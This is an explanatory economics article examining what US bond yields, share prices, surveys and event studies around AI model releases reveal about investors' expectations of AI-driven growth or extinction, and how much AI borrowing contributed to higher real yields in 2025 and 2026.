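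They also point out that people who expect extinction can borrow and spend without waiting for anyone else to agree. But lenders limit how much each of them can borrow, and a borrower's effect on interest rates depends on how much he spends, not on how sure he is of extinction, so rates would move only if a great many households did the same. Low yields are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't fear extinction.

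### Silicon Valley's expectations

People in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that another industrial revolution is close. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin said this belief doesn't appear in interest rates because bond investors as a group don't share it with any great confidence. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% that day, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within its historical range.

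He didn't think one side would have to be proved wrong soon. AI companies could keep growing very fast, and the economy could have a surge like the one in the late 1990s, without output growing by 30% a year. He thought growth could accelerate much more in the long run, perhaps in twenty years, if AI came close to automating all human labour. In his view, interest rates ruled out only the most extreme scenario over a short period.

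This account fits the arithmetic without assuming that the bond market has failed. People who are certain of a boom can build data centres with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but they can't move the 30-year yield by a quarter of a point unless they own about 7% of that wealth or persuade other investors. The account is also consistent with investors in general seeing a modest chance that the people in San Francisco are right, because a 10% chance of explosive growth would add no more than 0.35 points, too little to detect in a yield of 2.75%.

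### Telling growth from extinction

If yields rose enough to suggest that investors took transformative AI seriously, economists couldn't tell from bonds alone whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, so they would have to look at other prices. Share prices are the obvious candidate, but growth raises both profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and which effect is larger depends on σ.

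If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, and we leave out risk, the price of a share relative to its current dividend is

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + g/σ − g)

Faster growth lowers share prices when σ is below one, because it raises the interest rate by more than it raises dividend growth, and raises them when σ is above one. With ρ at 4%, an increase in growth from 2% to 4% lowers share prices by 25% if σ is 0.5, leaves them unchanged if σ is 1 and raises them by 50% if σ is 2. One sentence in the November 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reverses this condition, stating that growth lowers share prices when σ is greater than one. The example that follows it, in which shares fall sharply on good news about growth when σ is 0.1, is correct.

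An extinction hazard lowers share prices whatever the value of σ. In the same example, a hazard of 1% a year lowers them by 14% to 25%. A rise in yields and a fall in share prices could therefore mean either extinction risk or faster growth with a low σ. The two are easier to tell apart if σ is above one, because faster growth would then raise both yields and share prices. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that the paper's estimates put σ below one, but the regressions in the 2023 draft imply a value of about 1.9.

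Shares in particular companies bring further complications. The draft notes that AI companies may not keep the profits they make. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, other laboratories might agree to give away a windfall, and a government might nationalise a firm with transformative technology. The winner might also be a private company whose shares the public can't buy. Halperin would like someone to work out why Nvidia, which designs AI chips, has gained so much more than TSMC, which manufactures them. Nvidia's gain points towards rapid growth if investors expect it to sell vastly more chips, but not if they expect it to charge high prices for a moderate number.

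| Evidence | If investors expect faster growth | If investors fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe real yields | Rise | Rise |
| Shares in general | Rise if σ is above one, fall if it is below | Fall |
| Land and commodities | Rise if AI can't replace them and rents outpace interest rates | Fall |
| Surveys of expected growth | Rise | Little change |

Land could become extremely valuable if AI replaces labour but still needs land for factories and power stations. But it is uncertain whether future production will work this way, and higher interest rates would push land prices down. Land prices also reflect what investors know less reliably than bond prices do, because someone who thinks a plot is too expensive can't easily bet against it.

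Surveys avoid the discounting problem by asking about growth directly. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that the average ten-year growth forecast from investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed in the latest figures he had seen. If yields rose while such forecasts didn't change, faster growth would be a less likely cause, but inflation or government borrowing could be responsible as well as extinction risk. An average forecast can also miss the beliefs of the investors with the most money at stake, and forecasters who give only their most likely number may leave out a 20% chance of a boom.

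An asset whose payments rose with the size of the economy would be a far better test. With σ at 1, the larger payments in a boom would exactly offset the lower value of each dollar, so expected growth wouldn't change its price. But a 20% chance of extinction before it matured would lower its price by 20%. Economists could compare it with an ordinary inflation-linked bond, which would fall by about 20% in either case. Chow and colleagues called in 2023 for liquid markets in GDP-linked bonds and similar contracts. Halperin later told Benzell and Fradkin that he occasionally searches for a market on long-run growth or advanced AI but still finds nothing good. The best he knew of was a contract on whether a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

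## How bond yields have moved when AI models were released

Changes in real yields are easier to interpret as evidence about AI than their level, because nobody knows what the level would be without AI. If yields tend to move in the same direction whenever news about AI arrives, investors are probably reacting to the news. Andrews and Farboodi studied releases of new AI models and found that long-term US yields fall around the release dates. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should instead rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth.

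### Thirty release dates

An event study measures how a price changes around dates on which similar news arrived. A single date is a poor guide because unrelated news can move the price too. For example, GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the bank's failure moved Treasuries. Averaging over many dates should cancel out the effects of unrelated news, as long as that news doesn't regularly coincide with AI model releases.

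Andrews and Farboodi studied model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the companies whose models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They counted only major updates to each company's main series, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. This gave them 31 releases on 30 dates, because Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

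The study tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also tried windows of 15 days. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. TIPS yields also fell. A drop of ten basis points raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

The windows overlap heavily, because thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days and the whole period has only about 800. A simple average would therefore count some market movements several times. Andrews and Farboodi instead use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. If one model comes out ten days after another, the regression splits the change on the day halfway between them into an effect five days after the first release and an effect five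 days before the second. This fully solves the problem only if yields respond in the same way to every release, so that Claude 2.1 has the same effect as GPT-4.

### Could the fall be a coincidence?

Thirty dates picked at random would also show some average change in yields. A p-value is the probability of finding a change at least as extreme as the actual one if releases had no connection with yields. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

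One of the two ways Andrews and Farboodi calculate p-values is a permutation test. They replace the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and rerun the regression. They do this 5,000 times and count how often random dates produce a fall in yields as large as the real one. The test assumes that within any year a company was equally likely to release a model on any trading day. But companies may respond to each other's releases, and in November 2025 three of the dates fell within a week. If yields happened to drop that month, the regression on the real dates would count the drop three times, which would seldom happen with random dates because they are rarely so close together.

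The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including these clusters, and moves the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If the releases matter, yields should fall more around them in the real history than in the shifted versions. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight dates after 7 July 2025. It also assumes that yields behaved in a similar way throughout, which is doubtful. The backward shifts pair the first four release dates with parts of 2022, when real yields were rising so fast that an ordinary fall looks unusual by comparison.

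Testing many bonds makes it more likely that at least one shows a significant fall by chance. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the largest change among the Treasuries and TIPS they tested with the largest change in each random or shifted sample. The table gives the corrected p-values, including those for two groups of releases that they separated using forecasts of AI progress.

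| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value gives a single p-value for both windows, which is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test. The longer window includes more unrelated news, so its higher p-values don't show that there is no effect, but the pooled evidence is still only suggestive.

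### Faster and slower progress

A new model can be better or worse than investors expected, so a release isn't always good news about AI. To tell good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system has to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They classified a release as "faster" if the median forecast moved to an earlier date between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as "slower" if it moved to a later one.

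The significant falls in yields all come from the faster group. If investors react as forecasters do, good news about AI lowers yields, and disappointing progress can't explain these falls.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ, especially with only 13 slower dates. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ranked the releases by how far forecasts moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. In the 15-day windows, yields tended to fall more when forecasts moved further forward. The correlation was about 0.6 for 20-year Treasuries and 10-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the 30-day windows, the correlation was much weaker, with a p-value of 0.441.

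The first of these p-values is lower than it should be because some release windows overlap. Two releases came out on 30 and 31 January 2025, so their windows are almost identical and have nearly the same changes in yields and forecasts, but the ranking test counts them as two independent observations. Three more release dates followed by the end of February.

The result for faster releases holds up reasonably well in other checks. It stays similar when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one date, including the one just after the bank failure. When they leave out two or three dates, it keeps its direction, but some combinations make it insignificant. At long maturities, it remains significant when they control for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and when they draw the random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Fed meetings,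 inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

It is harder to explain why yields don't rise around slower releases. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news overall. In a second Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones.

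This is weak support, because by autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95% and had little room to rise. Nearly all of the movement came from releases in 2022 and 2023, and only two of the 13 slower dates are in those years, so we can learn very little from the question about the other eleven. Investors also may not respond to the pace of AI progress at all, and other news may have lowered yields in the weeks when forecasters happened to become more optimistic.

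### Yields fall before the release

Yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before a model comes out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, but a week's early access can't explain a fall that starts earlier. Investors may have already heard rumours about how good the model was, or something unrelated to AI may have been lowering yields.

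Narrower windows include less unrelated news. PIMCO measured changes in the real forward yield for five to ten years ahead on release days only. Over 43 release days since January 2023, this yield fell by about 100 basis points in total. If it typically moves by six basis points a day, the total for 43 random days would often be 40 points above or below zero but seldom 100. PIMCO didn't test whether its result could be due to chance, and its list includes releases by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Christensen and Rudebusch found that estimates of r* fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in three-day windows around AI news.

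Ten basis points for each of 30 dates would add up to 300 basis points, far more than either of these totals. Investors may react gradually, in which case the narrow windows miss part of the effect. Otherwise, the wide windows probably include falls that AI didn't cause. All three studies find that yields fell, but they disagree on how much.

### What the ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices can rule out

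Yields could fall because AI news makes extinction or a post-scarcity society seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found a way to test whether this could be the whole explanation. They compare a nominal Treasury with a TIPS zero-coupon bond that pays on the same date. Suppose the Treasury costs 40 cents and the TIPS costs 60 cents, and investors then lower the chance of extinction before that date from 10% to 5%. Each bond is now worth 0.95/0.90 times as much as before, so the prices rise to 42.2 and 63.3 cents. The ratio between them is still two thirds. For bonds with n years to run, the ratio is

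Treasury price / TIPS price = [(1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield)]^(−n)

A change in this ratio therefore means that investors have changed their minds about something other than the probability of a future in which money is worthless. Around AI releases, the ratio rises at long maturities. The rise is marginally significant from nine years and clearer for longer bonds. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that changes in the odds of extinction or post-scarcity can't be the only cause of the change in yields.

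They also point out the most obvious reason for the rise, that investors expect lower inflation in the long run. Lower expected inflation would raise the ratio by itself, so the test can't rule out that real yields fell entirely because of less fear of extinction. To rule this out, economists would need to compare two assets that both protect against inflation, such as a TIPS and a GDP-linked bond.

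Around slower releases, breakeven inflation rates, a measure of expected inflation, fall at all maturities, and most at short ones. Around faster releases, they rise slightly but not significantly at short maturities and fall at long ones. This fits the view that AI first adds to demand and only later makes production cheaper. But the evidence is weak, since even the fall at the longest maturities is only marginally significant.

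### How large the changes in belief would have to be

Andrews and Farboodi also estimate how far investors' beliefs would have to change to produce these falls. They use a simple model in which everyone can insure against every risk, and the economy behaves like one person who consumes the total. The model concerns real rates ten or more years ahead, because AI's effects on growth may take time to begin. These rates fell about 0.098 percentage points per release, relative to ordinary dates. About 1% of random samples showed a larger fall.

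The Ramsey rule with an extinction hazard, r = ρ + h + g/σ, gives two simple explanations for the fall in yields. If only h changed, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. If only g changed, expected annual growth fell by 0.098σ points per release. Andrews and Farboodi set relative risk aversion at 2, which makes σ equal to 0.5 and the fall in expected growth 0.049 points.

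These numbers are small for a single release, but over 30 releases they would mean that investors lowered expected growth by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large. They also consider the model's assumptions implausible, because real people can't insure against losing their jobs to AI.

The estimates look even less plausible with other values of σ. With σ at 1.9, which the international evidence on growth and real rates suggests, expected growth would have fallen by about 5.6 percentage points. Unless other news had raised their forecasts, investors would now expect consumption to shrink every year. Extinction risk is no more plausible as an explanation. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 percentage points, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which adds up to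 at least 59% over thirty years. Real yields in 2022 were too low for investors to have believed this.

Some of this excess could come from multiplying by 30, since the windows overlap and news between releases may have pushed beliefs the other way. A lower term premium could account for another part. PIMCO used a Federal Reserve model to separate expected short rates from the term premium, and found that the lower premium explained about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. If so, beliefs about growth or extinction would need to have changed only about half as much.

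Good news about AI could also lower yields through inequality, a glut of savings or better public finances, as in the models of Maresca, Caballero, and Kung and colleagues. Andrews and Farboodi think their data can't settle which of these explanations is right.

### Did Treasuries become safer?

The last of these explanations is that AI news made investors less worried that the US government would default. If so, insurance against default should have become cheaper, but the price of five-year insurance on US government debt mostly moved as it did around random dates. Some changes early in the windows for faster releases were significant, but they didn't last. Five-year Treasury yields still fell, so lower default risk is unlikely to be the main reason.

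Credit spreads, the extra yield on corporate bonds over Treasuries, provide a second check. If good news about AI had made only the government safer, Treasury yields would have fallen more than corporate yields, and spreads would have widened around faster releases. Instead, they narrowed slightly, though not significantly. Spreads widened around slower releases, perhaps because disappointing progress made investors worry about companies that had borrowed to invest in AI.

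Andrews and Farboodi interpret the spreads cautiously because AI also changes the risk of lending to companies. If good news makes both the government and companies safer to lend to, spreads may not move.

Default insurance prices also don't test most of Kung and colleagues' argument, namely the parts about inflation, the term premium and the convenience yield. The prices are evidence against the idea that investors had feared an outright default, but investors could still have become less worried that the government would let inflation erode its debts. The rise in Treasury prices relative to TIPS fits that explanation.

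### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these releases were closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the event study with 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones, including models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The table shows the change in yields, in basis points relative to the trend, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

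| Treasury maturity | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

Yields at all but the shortest maturity fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of open-weight ones. The difference is highly significant, but the rise around open-weight releases is less certain. Its p-value for the 30-year bond is 0.06, and the rise is harder to distinguish from the trend in five-day windows or with controls for other economic news. When Björkegren combined both kinds of release, the average effect was close to zero.

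One problem with the original result is the size of the total effect it implies. If each of the 15 releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study lowered yields by ten basis points, together they would have lowered them by 1.5 percentage points in two years. Treasury yields averaged about 4.25% at the time, so AI would have been one of the largest influences on the bond market. If open-weight releases push yields back up, the total effect could be small, which would solve this problem.

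Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is also unclear why the distinction between them would matter for yields. It might matter because open-weight models spread the gains from AI more widely. Many more companies can build on them, which could increase borrowing for investment, and workers and small firms may keep more of the benefit. Open-weight models also tend to be less advanced than closed ones, and many come from China. But Björkegren found no consistent difference in yields according to a model's performance, its distance from the best model at the time or, among open-weight models, whether a Chinese company made it.

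About half of the effect seems to come from inflation. The gap between open and closed releases is 15 to 18 basis points for 30-year TIPS, compared with about 30 for Treasuries. Expected inflation rises around open-weight releases and falls around closed ones. The explanations based on growth and saving don't account for this.

Björkegren's study also weakens the case that investors respond to the pace of progress. Using the same Metaculus question, he found no meaningful difference in how yields moved around releases that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample. Yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast forward, but the result was less significant, which is consistent with open-weight releases having a weaker or opposite effect.

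With 47 releases in less than three years, most trading days fall within several release windows. The regression estimates how much of each day's movement in yields to attribute to open-weight releases and how much to closed ones, and small changes in its assumptions could change those estimates. Björkegren cautions that the pattern might come from some other difference between the two sets of dates.

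### What changed after the 2025 version

The first widely read version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi appeared in 2025 and used half as many dates. Its findings surprised the researchers. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought that growth expectations might rise, and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising". (The article says that bond prices fell, but they rose.)

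| | 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Companies | Five, including DeepSeek | Four, without DeepSeek |
| Trading days on each side | 5 and 15 | 15 and 30 |
| Measure | Median change | Regression that allows for overlap |
| P-value, 30-year Treasury, 15 days, uncorrected | 0.038 | 0.01 |
| Implied fall per release in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |

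The main result held in the later version, but the implied change in beliefs per release roughly halved. The earlier version also included a test that counts against the idea that releases contain a lot of news. If investors learn more than usual when a model comes out, yields should move more than usual in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi expected to find this, but the movements were unusual only in their direction, and their typical size was no larger than around random dates.

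The maturities at which yields fell have also changed. In the 2025 version, the significant falls were mostly in long-term bonds, and Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested investors expected the effects of AI to arrive in a few years. In the 2026 version, yields on one-year and two-year Treasuries also fall around faster releases, and the largest falls among TIPS are at short maturities. Expectations about growth in the 2030s can't easily explain a fall in two-year yields. Investors may instead have expected the Fed to set lower rates, because of either AI or other news.

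The two versions also differ in some other choices, which the corrected p-values don't account for. The 2025 version dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to March 2024 and OpenAI's o1 to December, while the 2026 version dates them to May and September. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi focused on a Metaculus question about a weaker form of general AI, and its forecast dates moved earlier around releases. They now sort the releases using a more demanding question, for which forecasts showed no clear movement in the 2025 sample.

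The 2025 releases are the closest thing to a new test of the original result, which came from the two years before. Andrews and Farboodi left 2025 out of their main sample because new tariffs and other US policy changes were also moving bonds. When they analysed 2025 separately, yields again fell around the nine faster releases, but the estimate was imprecise because there were so few dates.

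## How much of the rise in real yields since 2020 comes from AI

Yields have tended to fall when the best-known AI models came out, yet real yields are now far higher than before ChatGPT. The US 30-year real yield averaged 0.43% in January 2020, −0.44% in November 2021 and 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. In mid-August it was about 3%, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). By mid-November, 10-year and 30-year real yields were at their highest in more than two decades, according to the economist Robin Brooks's *The Fed Is Making a Terrible Mistake* (2026). The 10-year real yield rose from 2.36% in mid-July (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*) to 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

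Estimates of r* have risen much less than real yields. In the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use, r* rose 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points, or 1.16 on average, from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Surveys of professional forecasters show a rise of about one point. The 30-year real yield rose 2.9 points between November 2021 and September 2025, so the rise in r* explains perhaps two fifths of that. The rest would have to come from higher term and liquidity premiums, or from the high short-term rates that investors expect over the next few years.

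### Most of the rise came before the AI boom

The FRED averages and Robertson's August figure show when the 30-year real yield moved.

| Period | 30-year real yield | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to November 2021 | 0.43% to −0.44% | −0.87 |
| November 2021 to November 2022 | −0.44% to 1.60% | +2.04 |
| November 2022 to October 2023 | 1.60% to 2.48% | +0.88 |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | 2.48% to 2.58% | +0.10 |
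| December 2025 to mid-August 2026 | 2.58% to about 3.0% | +0.4 |

About 60% of the yield's total rise from its 2021 low came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to bring down inflation. AI is very unlikely to have caused that part of the rise.

The next two years also fit poorly with AI being the main cause. Between October 2023 and December 2025, AI companies released most of their important models and the five largest technology investors greatly increased their capital spending, but the 30-year real yield hardly changed. AI could still have mattered by keeping yields from falling. Inflation was well below its 2022 peak, and the Fed cut its policy rate in 2024 and 2025, so some fall in long yields would not have been surprising.

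### What the technology firms borrow

The case that AI has raised real yields is strongest for 2026, because the firms building data centres now borrow much more to pay for them, whereas until recently they mostly used their own profits. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Sales were already high in 2025, when Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* puts those of the five largest firms at more than three times the average of the previous five years.

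These borrowers also seem unusually willing to pay high rates. According to Fortune, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they expect such high returns from AI that "they don't really care what they're paying". If so, higher yields will do little to discourage them, and other borrowers will have to borrow less. Several fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) think the companies' borrowing has already pushed up Treasury yields.

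Bond sales are only one way AI projects add to the supply of long-term debt. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Dallas Fed article by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, describes two others. Some data-centre developers borrow from private lenders at a floating rate and then use a swap, a contract to exchange interest payments, to make the rate fixed. Whoever takes the other side of the swap receives fixed payments for years and so bears much the same interest-rate risk as the owner of a long bond. The technology firms may also crowd out banks, which usually swap their own fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt. Investors then have more interest-rate risk to hold even if total borrowing stays the same.

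A dollar that a firm spends on a data centre uses up savings much as a dollar of government deficit does, so estimates of how deficits affect interest rates give a rough idea of how large the effect of AI spending could be. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 study by Thomas Laubach, in which a rise of one percentage point in the projected deficit, relative to GDP, raises long-term real rates by about 25 basis points. They also cite a 2024 survey of the research, in which the effect is only 1 to 6 basis points. The five firms' capital spending was about 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. This increase of 1.8 points would add about 45 basis points to real yields on Laubach's estimate, or between 2 and 11 on the survey's range.

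The 30-year real yield has risen by about 140 basis points since November 2022, so AI investment could account for between almost none and about a third of the rise. The upper figure is probably too high. The firms spend some of the money abroad, the estimates of how deficits affect yields assume that the extra borrowing will last, and deficits may raise yields partly by causing worries about the government's finances, which building data centres doesn't do.

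The prices of the technology firms' own bonds suggest that AI borrowing has raised Treasury yields less than the firms' yields. PIMCO finds that the spreads between the firms' long-term bonds and Treasuries have widened, especially at 30 years, while those of other non-financial companies have not. If AI debt had raised the yields of all long bonds equally, the firms' spreads wouldn't have changed. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that AI debt affects Treasuries most when investors regard the two as close substitutes, and wider spreads make them less alike.

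In June 2026, a PIMCO article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributed just 13 basis points of the recent rise in yields to a higher term premium and most of the rest to expectations about interest rates. PIMCO took this as evidence that AI borrowing was not the cause, since an oversupply of long bonds should raise the term premium. But AI investment can also raise yields by adding to demand, which gives the Fed a reason to keep rates higher. Because that effect would be counted under interest-rate expectations, PIMCO's breakdown is evidence against the supply of AI bonds as the cause but does little to show whether AI spending raised yields.

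### The offset from housing

Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed compares the roughly $1 trillion that the five largest investors in data centres may spend in 2027 with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion a year. An increase that large would normally raise real rates considerably. But total investment has stayed flat relative to GDP since 2018, because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk while spending on computing equipment has grown.

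High interest rates discourage housebuilding, and data centres have made construction materials and labour more expensive. The Minneapolis Fed concludes that AI is heating the economy moderately. Cristina Arellano says that AI "definitely is" a force raising the natural rate in the short and medium run, although weakness elsewhere offsets much of the effect.

Flat total investment doesn't show how much AI has raised yields, because AI firms may have outbid housebuilders for savings or used savings that housebuilders didn't want. Weaker housebuilding has offset the growth in AI spending, but this may not last. If housebuilding recovered while AI spending kept growing, the two would compete for the same savings and builders, which would put more upward pressure on real yields than there has been so far.

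### Deficits and the week AI shares fell

The US government's deficit this year, about $1.9 trillion or 6% of GDP, is far larger than technology firms' borrowing. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks argues that the deficit is the main reason for high long-term yields. Companies' borrowing to cover spending above their earnings is far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while the government's looks large by historical standards.

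Brooks tested this argument in the first week of November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen too. Brooks found that the forward yield for the ten years from 2036 didn't fall. Two-year yields also rose by five basis points after a strong jobs report that Friday, more than Brooks would have expected if growth depended heavily on AI.

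One week is a small sample, and an election that week could have changed what investors expected of the budget. Share prices can also fall without changing how much firms will borrow over the next year, because the firms have already ordered chips and begun construction. Any effect of today's borrowing on interest rates should be strongest over the next few years and weakest from 2036 to 2046. Brooks's test is therefore better evidence that investors hadn't been expecting much AI-driven growth in that later period than it is about the effect of bond sales in 2026.

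The size of the deficit alone also doesn't explain why long real yields rose in 2026. The deficit has been around 6% of GDP since 2023, and yields were flat for most of that time. Something else must have changed in 2026, such as investors' confidence that Congress will eventually reduce the deficit.

### Oil prices and the Fed

Some of the latest rise has little to do with AI or the deficit. *The Fed Is Causing This Meltdown* (Brooks, 2026) reports that by 21 November oil had fallen more than 20% in a month, so investors expected lower inflation. Nominal yields would normally have fallen too, but Fed officials were arguing for further rate increases, so nominal yields rose and real yields jumped. Brooks considers this a mistake by the Fed, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

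The earlier part of the 2026 rise has a similar explanation. On 24 September the nominal 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2004. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, linked the sell-off to renewed fear of inflation after a very strong report on the economy. On the same day, Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February came from real yields and little from expected inflation. Both can be right, because investors who fear inflation but trust the Fed to fight it expect higher short-term real rates without changing their long-run inflation forecasts.

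An AI investment boom could produce the same pattern. A Barclays strategist told BNN Bloomberg (2026) in June that rising real yields and stable inflation expectations were what one would expect if AI raised demand for capital now and made production cheaper later. BNN Bloomberg nevertheless ranked Fed policy, inflation, deficits and foreign demand for safe assets above AI as influences on Treasuries. Real yields in Britain and Germany are also at their highest in more than a decade. Investors can move money between countries, so American data centres may have helped raise those yields, but an investor quoted by Robertson thinks spending on defence, energy and infrastructure matters more in Europe.

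### Adding up the days with news

Christensen and Rudebusch tried to trace the rise in r* to particular kinds of news. They borrowed a method from Sebastian Hillenbrand, who found that almost all of the fall in long-term US interest rates between 1989 and 2021 happened in three-day windows around Fed meetings. The method adds up the changes in a yield over only the day before a piece of news, the day itself and the day after.

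Their list of fiscal news has 52 dates, including official cost estimates for new laws, votes on the budget and the Georgia Senate elections of January 2021, which gave Democrats control of Congress. For AI, they followed Andrews and Farboodi and used 26 release dates up to September 2025. The table shows how much each estimate of r* rose from its low to 30 September 2025, in basis points, and how much of that rise came in each kind of window.

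| Data behind the r* estimate | All days | Fiscal news | AI releases | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS | +96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| Treasuries, TIPS and surveys of forecasters | +147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | +123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for how easily they trade | +100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about 20% of the average rise, and this may be an overestimate because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included many dates. The effect isn't statistically significant. The falls around AI releases are significant at the 10% level in three of the four models, but only one meets the usual 5% standard.

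On their own, the moves in the three kinds of window would have lowered r* by about 0.28 percentage points. If the windows hardly overlap, r* must have risen by roughly 1.4 percentage points on other days. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Because r* has also risen in many other countries, they suggest looking for global causes, such as Asian exporters and oil producers buying fewer Western bonds, or investors demanding more compensation for inflation after the post-Covid surge.

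This evidence and Brooks's explanation could both be right, because they concern different things. Brooks is explaining the past year's nominal long-term yields, which include a term premium. The four models remove term premiums, and their data leave out most of that year. Christensen and Rudebusch cite research on the same Georgia elections that found expected government debt affected term premiums more than r*. Deficits could therefore have raised the 30-year Treasury yield considerably while barely changing r*.

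The method may also miss news that arrives slowly, such as an ageing population or a growing debt. Investors may have gradually become more worried about deficits, for example. Christensen and Rudebusch considered whether investors wait for Fed meetings to make such judgements, as Hillenbrand's results suggest they once did. But since 2020, yields have fallen around those meetings while rising overall.

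### How yields can fall on release dates and still rise

The AI windows cover only 75 of the study's 1,431 trading days. Over those days, the 10-year real yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day, or about 97 basis points in total. On the other 1,356 days, it rose by an average of 0.19 basis points a day, or about 258 basis points in total. The yield therefore rose by about 1.6 percentage points over the whole period, despite the large fall around AI releases.

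Some of the rise on other days could also come from AI. Investors learn mainly what the technology can do from a model release. They learn how much a company will borrow and build when it reports quarterly results or sells bonds, and those dates aren't in the sample. Good news about AI's abilities could have lowered yields, for instance by making workers save more, while news of bigger data centres raised them. An event study of capital spending announcements and large bond sales would test the borrowing explanation more directly than one of model releases.

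The study's data also end on 30 September 2025, just as technology firms began to borrow more heavily, so they can't show whether that borrowing raised yields in 2026. For the period they cover, the data don't support the view that AI raised r*, and most of the increase in r* came between 2021 and 2023, before the spending boom. Inflation and the Fed's response seem the most likely reasons for the rise in yields over those years, though they don't easily explain why investors also began to expect higher real rates five to ten years ahead.

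### Building data centres or expecting explosive growth

AI could have raised yields without investors expecting explosive growth. A company that hopes to earn 15% from a data centre will borrow at 6% whether it expects the economy to grow by 2% or 30% a year. Either way, its borrowing uses up savings and pushes up interest rates. AI investment could therefore have raised yields by the estimated 2 to 45 basis points even if bond investors' expectations for the 2040s hadn't changed.

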